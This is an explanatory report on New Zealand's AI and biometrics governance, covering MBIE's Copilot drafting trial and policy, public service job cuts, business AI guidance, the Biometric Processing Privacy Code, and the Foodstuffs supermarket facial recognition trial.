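Before the trial, many MBIE officials were already using Copilot for ministers' letters, and teams used it in different ways. Officials were unsure when to tell ministers or the public that they had used it, a year after the GCDO had advised agencies to be open about such use. Templer and Jackson recommended mandatory human sign-off, a framework for governance and transparency, and expanding AI to other work. MBIE is extending Copilot drafting to more portfolios. It had also scheduled tests of AI agents, which can carry out several steps of the process themselves, to start in November 2026.

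### MBIE's abandoned AI policy

In the same month as the trial, MBIE dropped the internal AI policy it had been preparing. Its AI Council had asked for one around May 2025, and a group from six units, including legal, ethics and privacy, had worked on it. Staff and the PSA made almost 90 submissions. They raised concerns about Māori data sovereignty, training, and how the ministry would assess risks and approve uses.

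The Government Chief Digital Officer's current published advice is that agencies should develop and share policies on generative AI. The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which wrote the government's AI guidance for businesses, did not follow that advice and faced no penalty. MBIE said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through existing oversight of technology. A large organisation can reasonably avoid writing a separate policy for every kind of software, and MBIE disclosed in a 2025 information release that it had guidance for staff on Copilot, in line with its general IT policy.

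The PSA said it had heard nothing about the policy since January and that MBIE had not told it about the trial. It also complained that the ministry had given it only a day's notice before switching on Copilot in 2025. Its national secretary, Fleur Fitzsimons, argued that the trial showed AI works only when staff are trained and a person checks every word.

Other ministries have written simple rules. At the end of 2024, the Ministry for the Environment's *Extract of Intranet guidance on AI use* (2024) told staff to use only approved tools, enter nothing classified "in confidence" or above, and declare their use of AI where appropriate. However, official documents reported in Pennington's *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (2026) show that police broke their own safeguards several times when using generative AI in investigations in 2024 and 2025, and used unapproved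 workarounds to speed up criminal cases.

### The planned job cuts

Careful review will be harder if agencies lose many experienced staff. In May 2026 Finance Minister Nicola Willis announced plans to cut 8,700 core public service jobs, leaving about 55,000 by mid-2029. The government wanted to save NZ$2.4 billion over four years, partly by using more AI, according to Indian Weekender's *Govt plans AI-driven public service overhaul, 10,000 jobs at risk*.

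Officials had warned Goldsmith that a target of 55,000 could increase the risks to performance and advised allowing two more years, according to documents in RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026). Roche, the Public Service Commissioner, supported the 2029 date and wrote that it would require a much more aggressive approach to AI. He is also the GCDO, so he is now responsible for the guidance on adopting AI safely while pressing for faster adoption. RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or the cost of the extra AI. The Public Service Commission had also told ministers that many back-office staff support frontline services indirectly, so cutting them carelessly could harm services and slow the uptake of new technology.

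The PSA accepts that AI can make public servants more productive but argues that no country has used it to replace them on this scale. In a poll the union commissioned, 53% of New Zealanders rejected the plan to replace some of the workers with AI (PSA, *Poll*, 2026). The union released the result as it launched a campaign to change the government.

MBIE's trial partly supports both sides. With good reference material, Copilot could save a lot of time on routine letters. But someone still had to know the policy well enough to notice a false statement, and the assessors recommended that new staff work without AI for six months to learn the job. An agency that replaced its junior drafters with AI might later run short of people able to check the drafts.

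### The business guidance

MBIE's guidance for businesses is also voluntary. It covers firms of every size, including sole traders and non-profits, but focuses on those that use AI systems, since few New Zealand firms build them. MBIE's *About this guidance* lets each business decide how relevant each part is to it, and reminds it to follow the law as well. The guidance has three parts. A bicycle shop that wants a chatbot for its website might apply them as follows.

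- **Purpose.** The owner decides what the chatbot is for, such as answering questions about repairs and opening hours when the shop is closed. The owner also decides how to tell whether it is working, perhaps by reading a sample of its answers every week.
- **Business foundations.** The shop already has ways of protecting customers' details, choosing suppliers and handling complaints, and it extends them to the chatbot. The owner asks the supplier where it stores conversations and whether it trains models on them.
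- **AI-specific considerations.** The law firm Russell McVeagh lists data, AI outputs and human involvement in decisions among the topics here. The owner gives the chatbot current prices and repair terms, tests it with awkward questions and has it pass refund disputes to a member of staff. When the supplier updates the model, the owner tests it again.

A small firm could follow most of MBIE's guidance without a lawyer, but MBIE would not know if the firm followed none of it. In a government survey of nearly 10,000 businesses, 52% were using AI and another 18% planned to, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand businesses report productivity gains from AI* (2026). Almost 60% of those using AI reported higher productivity, and nearly 90% reported no change in overall employment. The reported results do not include whether these firms had read MBIE's guidance, so they cannot show that the guidance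 encouraged adoption or made it safer.

In November 2026 the Commerce Commission issued its own guidance on how the Fair Trading Act and the Commerce Act, New Zealand's main competition law, apply to AI. The Commission's deputy chair, Anne Callinan, said in a statement that businesses stay accountable whether people, algorithms or AI systems make the decisions (Xinhua, *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses*, 2026). Competition law could be relevant if, for example, rival bicycle shops used the same software to coordinate their prices. The Commission also wants boards to keep track of where their firms use AI and how it influences decisions. The guidance creates no new duties, but the Commission can take businesses to court.

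### Whether the guidance is thin or disjointed

When the Framework came out, ITP's *Govt’s plan on a page for public sector AI* pointed out that it was a single slide. Tweedie, who later joined the GCDO's panel, called it "sorely lacking in much-needed detail". She asked what "responsibly" meant, and whether "safe" referred to discrimination or to killer robots. She also saw nothing about teaching public servants to use AI well, although one of the Framework's pillars covers skills.

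At the launch, the Department of Internal Affairs promised further tools and an update of the generative AI advice. According to Scoop, Collins described the February guidance as part of "a suite of tools". That guidance is about 40 pages long and covers training, false output and discrimination, so for generative AI it addresses much of Tweedie's complaint. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* now lists a toolkit as well.

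The documents still do not fit together well. *The GCDO's PSAIF and RAIG are not currently a unified guidance framework*, a critique of the Framework (PSAIF) and the generative AI guidance (RAIG), accepts the Framework as a strategy but finds it hard to use alongside the guidance. The GCDO arranged the guidance around the OECD AI Principles instead of the Framework's version of them. The critique also faults the guidance for omitting the Treaty and the transparency duties in the Official Information Act. The February 2025 text mentions official information requests only as a task AI could speed up. According to the critique, MBIE's business guidance has better advice on training data, copyright and Māori data, even though it is the Crown that has commitments to Māori.

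The GCDO tells agencies to read the Framework and the generative AI guidance together, but adding more documents will not make them easier to combine. The ministry replying to the visa letter would find the privacy steps in the generative AI guidance, the reminder about official information law in the Framework, and fuller advice on Māori data in a guide for businesses. A large ministry has lawyers who can put these together, but a small agency may not, and would probably gain more from a single checklist than from another guide.

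## Binding rules for facial recognition and other biometrics

Unlike the guidance for agencies and businesses, the Biometrics Code has legal force, and the Privacy Commissioner could make it without a new statute.

### From position paper to code

In 2021 a position paper from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner held that the Privacy Act's principles and tools were "currently sufficient" for biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *NZ privacy advocates laws need revamp to reflect biometric surveillance realities*. Ministers later took much the same view of AI in general. After publishing the paper, the Office asked the public whether biometrics needed more regulation. Privacy Foundation New Zealand, an advocacy group, argued in 2022 that the Office needed to take a wider view.

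The Office then drafted a code and consulted on it twice, according to Buddle Findlay's *Privacy Commissioner Finds Foodstuffs' Use Of Facial Recognition Technology Justified*. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* says the draft required organisations to weigh both their need for the technology and its effect on people's privacy. Commissioner Michael Webster kept that duty in the final Code, which he issued in July 2025. The Code has applied to existing users as well as new ones since 3 August 2026, and Webster's office must begin a review by November 2028.

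### What the Code covers

Under the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025* (2025), biometric information can concern a physical feature, such as a face or fingerprint, or a habitual way of doing something, such as walking or typing. It includes both the original recording and the template, a numerical version that software extracts from it. A photo in a staff newsletter falls outside the Code until someone uses it for biometric processing, which takes three forms:

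- Verification is a one-to-one comparison that checks a claimed identity. A bank might compare a caller's voice with the recording on that customer's file.
- Identification is a one-to-many comparison that finds out who someone is, as when a shop checks each face at the door against a watchlist.
- Categorisation is automated analysis that infers someone's health, personality, mood, intentions or alertness, or assigns them to a group by age, sex, ethnicity or another demographic trait.

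The Code does not cover systems that rely mainly on human analysis, so a guard can compare faces with printed photos without following it. It also excludes health information that health agencies hold, which an older code covers. A hospital that scanned visitors' faces for security would probably still have to follow the biometrics code.

The definition of categorisation excludes consumer device features that only give users their own health or personal information, or entertain them. A watch that estimates its owner's stress level is therefore exempt from the categorisation rules. The intelligence agencies do not have to follow the rules on notices, fair collection or categorisation, but they must pass the same test as everyone else before they collect biometric information.

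### The test before collection

Rule 1 forbids an organisation to collect biometric information unless it meets five conditions:

1. It has a lawful purpose connected with its work.
2. Biometric processing is effective in achieving that purpose.
3. No alternative with less privacy risk could reasonably achieve the purpose as effectively.
4. The organisation has put reasonable privacy safeguards in place.
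5. It believes, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to the likely effects on people.

The third condition still allows an organisation to choose biometrics if a less intrusive method works noticeably less well.

The fifth requires the organisation to weigh the benefits against the privacy risks. These risks include errors that affect some ethnic groups more than others, surveillance that deters people from exercising their rights, and later use of the data for new purposes. A public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people concerned, need only outweigh the risk, but a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh it "to a substantial degree". A shop would therefore find it much harder to justify scanning faces to spot big spenders than to prevent assaults.

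An organisation that cannot yet show that the technology is effective, or that no less intrusive option would work, can run a trial for up to six months. It can extend the trial once, by up to six more months, if the trial has not met its objectives. It must still meet the other three conditions from the first day of the trial.

The organisation must also take account of the cultural effects on Māori. In Māori custom the head is tapu, or sacred, and a facial tattoo can record a person's ancestry, so a database of faces may cause offence even if the software makes no mistakes. The Code does not require the organisation to consult Māori or obtain their agreement, or specify how much weight to give these effects. Supporters of Māori data sovereignty want control over such data, which is much more than a duty to consider cultural effects. In the Commissioner's 2026 survey, Māori were more concerned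 than other respondents on almost every measure and had significantly less trust in government agencies, according to Biometric Update's *Privacy fears rise in New Zealand over AI, biometric data use*.

### Notices and the 2026 amendment

Before or when an organisation collects biometric information, it must take reasonable steps to tell people clearly that it is collecting the information, for what specific purpose, and whether they have an alternative. During a trial, it must also tell them how long the trial will last. If it is impracticable to give other details by then, such as how long it keeps the information and how to complain, it can give them soon afterwards.

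The organisation must tell people where to find its proportionality assessment if it has published one, or whether they can ask for a copy. But it does not have to publish the assessment, so outsiders may not be able to check the organisation's reasoning. It can also withhold the notice if telling people would defeat the purpose of the collection or hinder law enforcement.

These duties originally covered only information collected from the person concerned. In March 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner amended the Code to match the Privacy Act's new principle 3A on indirect collection. The change took effect on 1 May for new systems and on 3 August for those already running when the Code began. If one retailer sends another a photo of a suspected thief, and the second adds it to its facial recognition watchlist, the second must now take reasonable steps to tell the person, unless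 the first has already done so. But the exceptions are broad. The second retailer could stay silent if it reasonably believed that telling the person would defeat the purpose of the watchlist or seriously threaten someone's safety.

### Limits on inferring emotions and other traits

Rule 10 bans most biometric categorisation. An employer may not use software to judge an applicant's personality from a video interview, even if the applicant agrees, because the consent exception covers only health information. Software may detect an expression that anyone could see, such as a smile, but the ban applies if the software infers from the smile that the person is happy.

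One exception lets organisations estimate age, so a liquor shop could use a camera to check whether a customer looks old enough to buy wine, provided it passed the rule 1 test. Organisations may sort people by other demographic traits only if the Human Rights Act does not prohibit discrimination based on those traits, which rules out sex and ethnicity. They may also categorise people for research with ethical approval, or where necessary to help someone with a disability or reduce a serious threat to health or safety.

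The standard is lower for monitoring fatigue and attention. A trucking company could monitor its drivers for signs of sleepiness if it reasonably believed this was necessary to reduce a safety risk, even one that was not serious. A call centre could not use this safety ground to justify using the same software to identify bored staff.

### How the Foodstuffs trial worked

The best local evidence on supermarket watchlists comes from a trial by Foodstuffs North Island, the cooperative behind New World and Pak'nSave. The cooperative used facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Webster had recommended a trial and monitored it, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*.

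Cameras scanned each shopper's face on entry. The software turned the image into a template and compared it with a watchlist of people whom that store had linked to violence, threats or high-value theft. If the similarity score passed a threshold, the system alerted staff, and two trained employees were supposed to check the match before anyone acted.

The system scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting repeat visits, and deleted 99.999% of them within a minute, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). It produced 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Of the alerts, 1,208 were confirmed matches.

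Webster concluded in June 2025 that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He found that scanning everyone was highly intrusive, but that the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. He applied the Act's general principles because the Code did not exist yet. A supermarket that wanted to copy the system today would have to satisfy rule 1 of the Code.

### Applying the test to a supermarket

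The purpose requirement is the easiest to meet, because protecting staff and customers from violence is lawful and clearly connected with running a shop. But the supermarket would have to keep to that purpose. Simpson Grierson reports that, before making its system permanent, Foodstuffs had to make sure its watchlists did not expand to lower-level offences such as ordinary shoplifting.

The supermarket could cite the evaluation by the analytics firm Scarlatti as evidence that the system is effective. Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*. That is more than two million scans for each incident prevented. Staff approached the person after about half of the alerts, and Scarlatti's director attributed about half of the reduction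 to those approaches, RNZ (2024) reported.

The estimate is less reliable than it looks. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post by Sagen on a civil liberties group's website, uses the full inquiry report to show that stores without the technology sent in less data as the trial went on, which weakened the comparison with stores that had it. Foodstuffs also paid for the evaluation. Webster accepted that the system had reduced serious violence but urged some caution about the results.

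Assessing alternatives is the hardest part of the test. Sagen argues that the trial could not show whether something less intrusive would have worked as well. In Foodstuffs' survey, most customers broadly supported facial recognition, but most also preferred more security staff in principle. A supermarket would make a much stronger case if it tested the cameras against extra guards rather than against its usual practice.

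An organisation planning to use facial recognition could take most of its safeguards from Foodstuffs' supermarket trial. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists the main ones, including that staff could not put children or people they thought vulnerable on a watchlist, stores did not share their watchlists, and nobody could use the images to train software. Foodstuffs raised the alert threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, after two misidentifications. It deleted matched images by midnight if staff took no action, and kept watchlist images for two years.

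The supermarket would then have to weigh fewer assaults against the harm to innocent shoppers. Staff in the trial approached nine people whom they had mistaken for someone else and asked two of them to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025). The inquiry attributed all nine cases to human error. But the harm to a wrongly accused shopper is much the same whether staff or software made the mistake, and the two-person check is meant to catch these mistakes.

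The true number could be higher. Sagen points out that the inquiry report estimated up to 13 failures of the checking process and described another 104 cases with incomplete or unclear records. She counts all 117 as potential failures, and later in the post as actual ones. The figure of 117 is an upper limit, because missing notes do not prove that staff approached the wrong person, but the gaps make it impossible to know the error rate. The evaluator also thought facial recognition most likely made false approaches more common, because staff approached more people overall.

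Being barred from a supermarket is serious because two companies dominate the market. Simpson Grierson notes that 95% of New Zealanders visit a store belonging to one of the two main groups each week. In a small town, someone on a watchlist may have nowhere else to buy food.

The software may make more errors with some shoppers than with others. It came from overseas, and its developers had not trained it on New Zealand's population, though they had used similar groups in Australia. Webster could not be completely confident that it treated Māori and Pacific people fairly, and he told Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affected accuracy and staff responses. While the trial was still under review, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* criticised the company for gathering no evidence on racial discrimination. A woman whom staff had wrongly removed from a Rotorua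 supermarket took a discrimination case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal in December 2024.

On this evidence, a supermarket with a serious violence problem could probably show that the scheme was proportionate, provided its staff checked every alert. It would have more trouble proving that guards would be less effective. It would also have to consider the cultural effects on Māori, which a test of accuracy by skin tone would not cover.

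### Retailers and their critics

Retailers welcomed Webster's findings. Carolyn Young, chief executive of the industry body Retail NZ, told RNZ that shops were "crying out for proactive solutions" to violence and crime, which also threatened their finances. Employers have a legal duty to protect their staff, so a retailer can argue that waiting for perfect evidence leaves staff at risk.

Sagen thinks the trial was unlawful, because Foodstuffs did not prove that the technology was accurate or necessary. She also questions Webster's independence, since his office proposed the trial, worked closely with the company and then judged the result. Early involvement let his office insist on safeguards before scanning began, but also gave it a stake in the trial's success. A separate reviewer could have avoided that problem. Sagen also wants more attention to consent. Only 67% of surveyed customers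 knew that their store was using facial recognition, despite signs at the entrance.

The technology has since spread. The hardware chain Bunnings tested it in two Hamilton stores in early 2026 and had it in 32 North Island stores by June, according to Local Matters' *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai* (2026). Woolworths, the other large supermarket group, is now trialling it in two Auckland stores, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026), which retells an RNZ story. Woolworths says incidents involving weapons have risen 360% in four years. It first tested four suppliers' systems in an office, and it promises that a person will always be involved before staff act on an alert.

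Woolworths has not announced how long its trial will run, though the Code requires it to take reasonable steps to tell shoppers. The government's separate safeguards for retailers were still unfinished in December 2026. The justice minister's office refused to release the advice of a retail advisory group that had disbanded in May.

### Smart glasses

Smart glasses can record strangers without their noticing. Filming alone is not biometric processing, but using facial recognition to identify passers-by would be. Even then, the Code would often not apply, because it is part of the Privacy Act, which generally exempts people who collect information for personal or domestic purposes.

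The exemption no longer applies if someone collects, uses or shares the information in a "highly offensive" way. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026), Webster said this depends on how sensitive the footage is, how vulnerable the person is and whether the wearer tried to hide the filming, for instance by disabling the warning light. A man who secretly identified women in a bar and posted their names online might well lose the exemption, while a tourist who used the same feature to recognise a colleague they only half remembered probably would not.

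An employer gets no such exemption. If a shop gave its guards glasses that matched customers' faces to a watchlist, it would have to pass the same test as a shop with fixed cameras.

Webster said his concerns would grow if manufacturers added facial recognition to smart glasses, and he agreed that the law should be reviewed. He did not want people to assume that every wearer had bad intentions, since the glasses can describe the surroundings to blind people. One option under discussion is to narrow the personal-use exemption. Another is to put duties on manufacturers, so that rules apply to the glasses before millions of people are wearing them.

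### Enforcement and the call for stronger powers

The Code has no penalties of its own and relies on the Privacy Act's complaints process and compliance notices. Organisations can be fined under the Act for ignoring a notice but not for breaking the Code, so a retailer that broke the Code for months and then complied with a notice would not be fined.

The Commissioner usually begins with persuasion. In a 2026 case that did not involve biometrics, his staff found that the New Zealand arm of an overseas company had privacy policies written for foreign law. The company stopped answering their questions. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *PBN/3886 [2026] NZPrivCmr3* (2026), the Office then sent a critical comment to the parent company and to a body that accredits the local business, but did not publish the company's name. The Office thought this more likely to work than public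 criticism, although it meant other customers could not learn which company had ignored the regulator.

Privacy complaints to the Office rose by a fifth in the 2024/25 financial year, and reports of serious breaches rose by more than 40%, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner insists New Zealand's laws need modernising* (2025). In November 2025, Webster asked for much larger penalties, a right to have personal information deleted, stronger protection against automated decisions, and a requirement that organisations show how they comply, according to Scoop's *New Zealand Needs Privacy Act Modernisation*.

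The Privacy Commissioner repeated his call for a stronger Act on 25 November 2026. Besides the support for large court-ordered fines, he reported that 70% of New Zealanders supported a power to audit organisations and 67% supported small infringement penalties. Infringement penalties would suit simple failures, such as a missing sign at a shop door. Audits would be more useful for watchlists, because shoppers cannot see whether two trained people checked an alert.
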